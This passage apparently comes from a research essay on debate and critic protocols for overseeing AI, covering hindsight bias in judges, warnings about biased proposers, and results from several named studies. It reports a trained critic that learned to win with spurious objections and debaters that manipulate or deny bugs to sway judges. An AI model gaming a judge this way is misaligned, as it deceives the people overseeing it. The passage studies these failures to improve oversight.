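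Other teams have had less success with trained critics. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and others, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They also mention an experiment by Gould and others that simulated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In the illustration, training rewards the critic for the largest factor the judge will accept, even when the solution is right, rather than for a factor of exactly 1.5.

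### Naming the bias

An opponent who names hindsight bias would tell the judge that the brake seems well supported partly because she has had it in mind from the start. None of the experiments above included such an opponent. The nearest test was in Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, where the judge was told that proposers have a strong incentive to deny bugs and to treat their defence as potentially biased. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had this warning and accepted about 61% of wrong solutions after consultancy.

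Elasky and colleagues later removed the warning, along with three other instructions about checking programs and reaching verdicts. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing improved by 8.2 points on their combined measure in consultancy but hardly changed in debate. The gpt-oss judge got worse in every format, partly because it more often failed to present its verdict in the required form. Because all four instructions were removed together, the effect of the warning alone is unknown. The warning also concerned the proposer's motives, whereas hindsight bias would affect a judge even if the proposer were honest.

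The study by Liu and colleagues provides weak evidence that recognising a manipulation helps people resist it. Only 30% of the participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. But participants were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict. Someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be quicker to call it biased, so the verdict could have led them to identify the manipulation.

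Fischhoff correctly warned his participants that people overestimate what they would have known, and he had no stake in their answers. An opponent, however, can accuse the judge of hindsight bias whether the proposed answer is right or wrong, and one trained like Kenton and colleagues' critic would do so every time. Even if the judge believed the accusation, it would not help her tell which answer is true. If she lowered her confidence whenever she heard it, she would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

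An opponent could more usefully ask her to consider the opposite and reread the log assuming the motor failed. She can judge the result without trusting the opponent, and if a motor failure explains the entries badly, she has better reason to believe that the brake failed.
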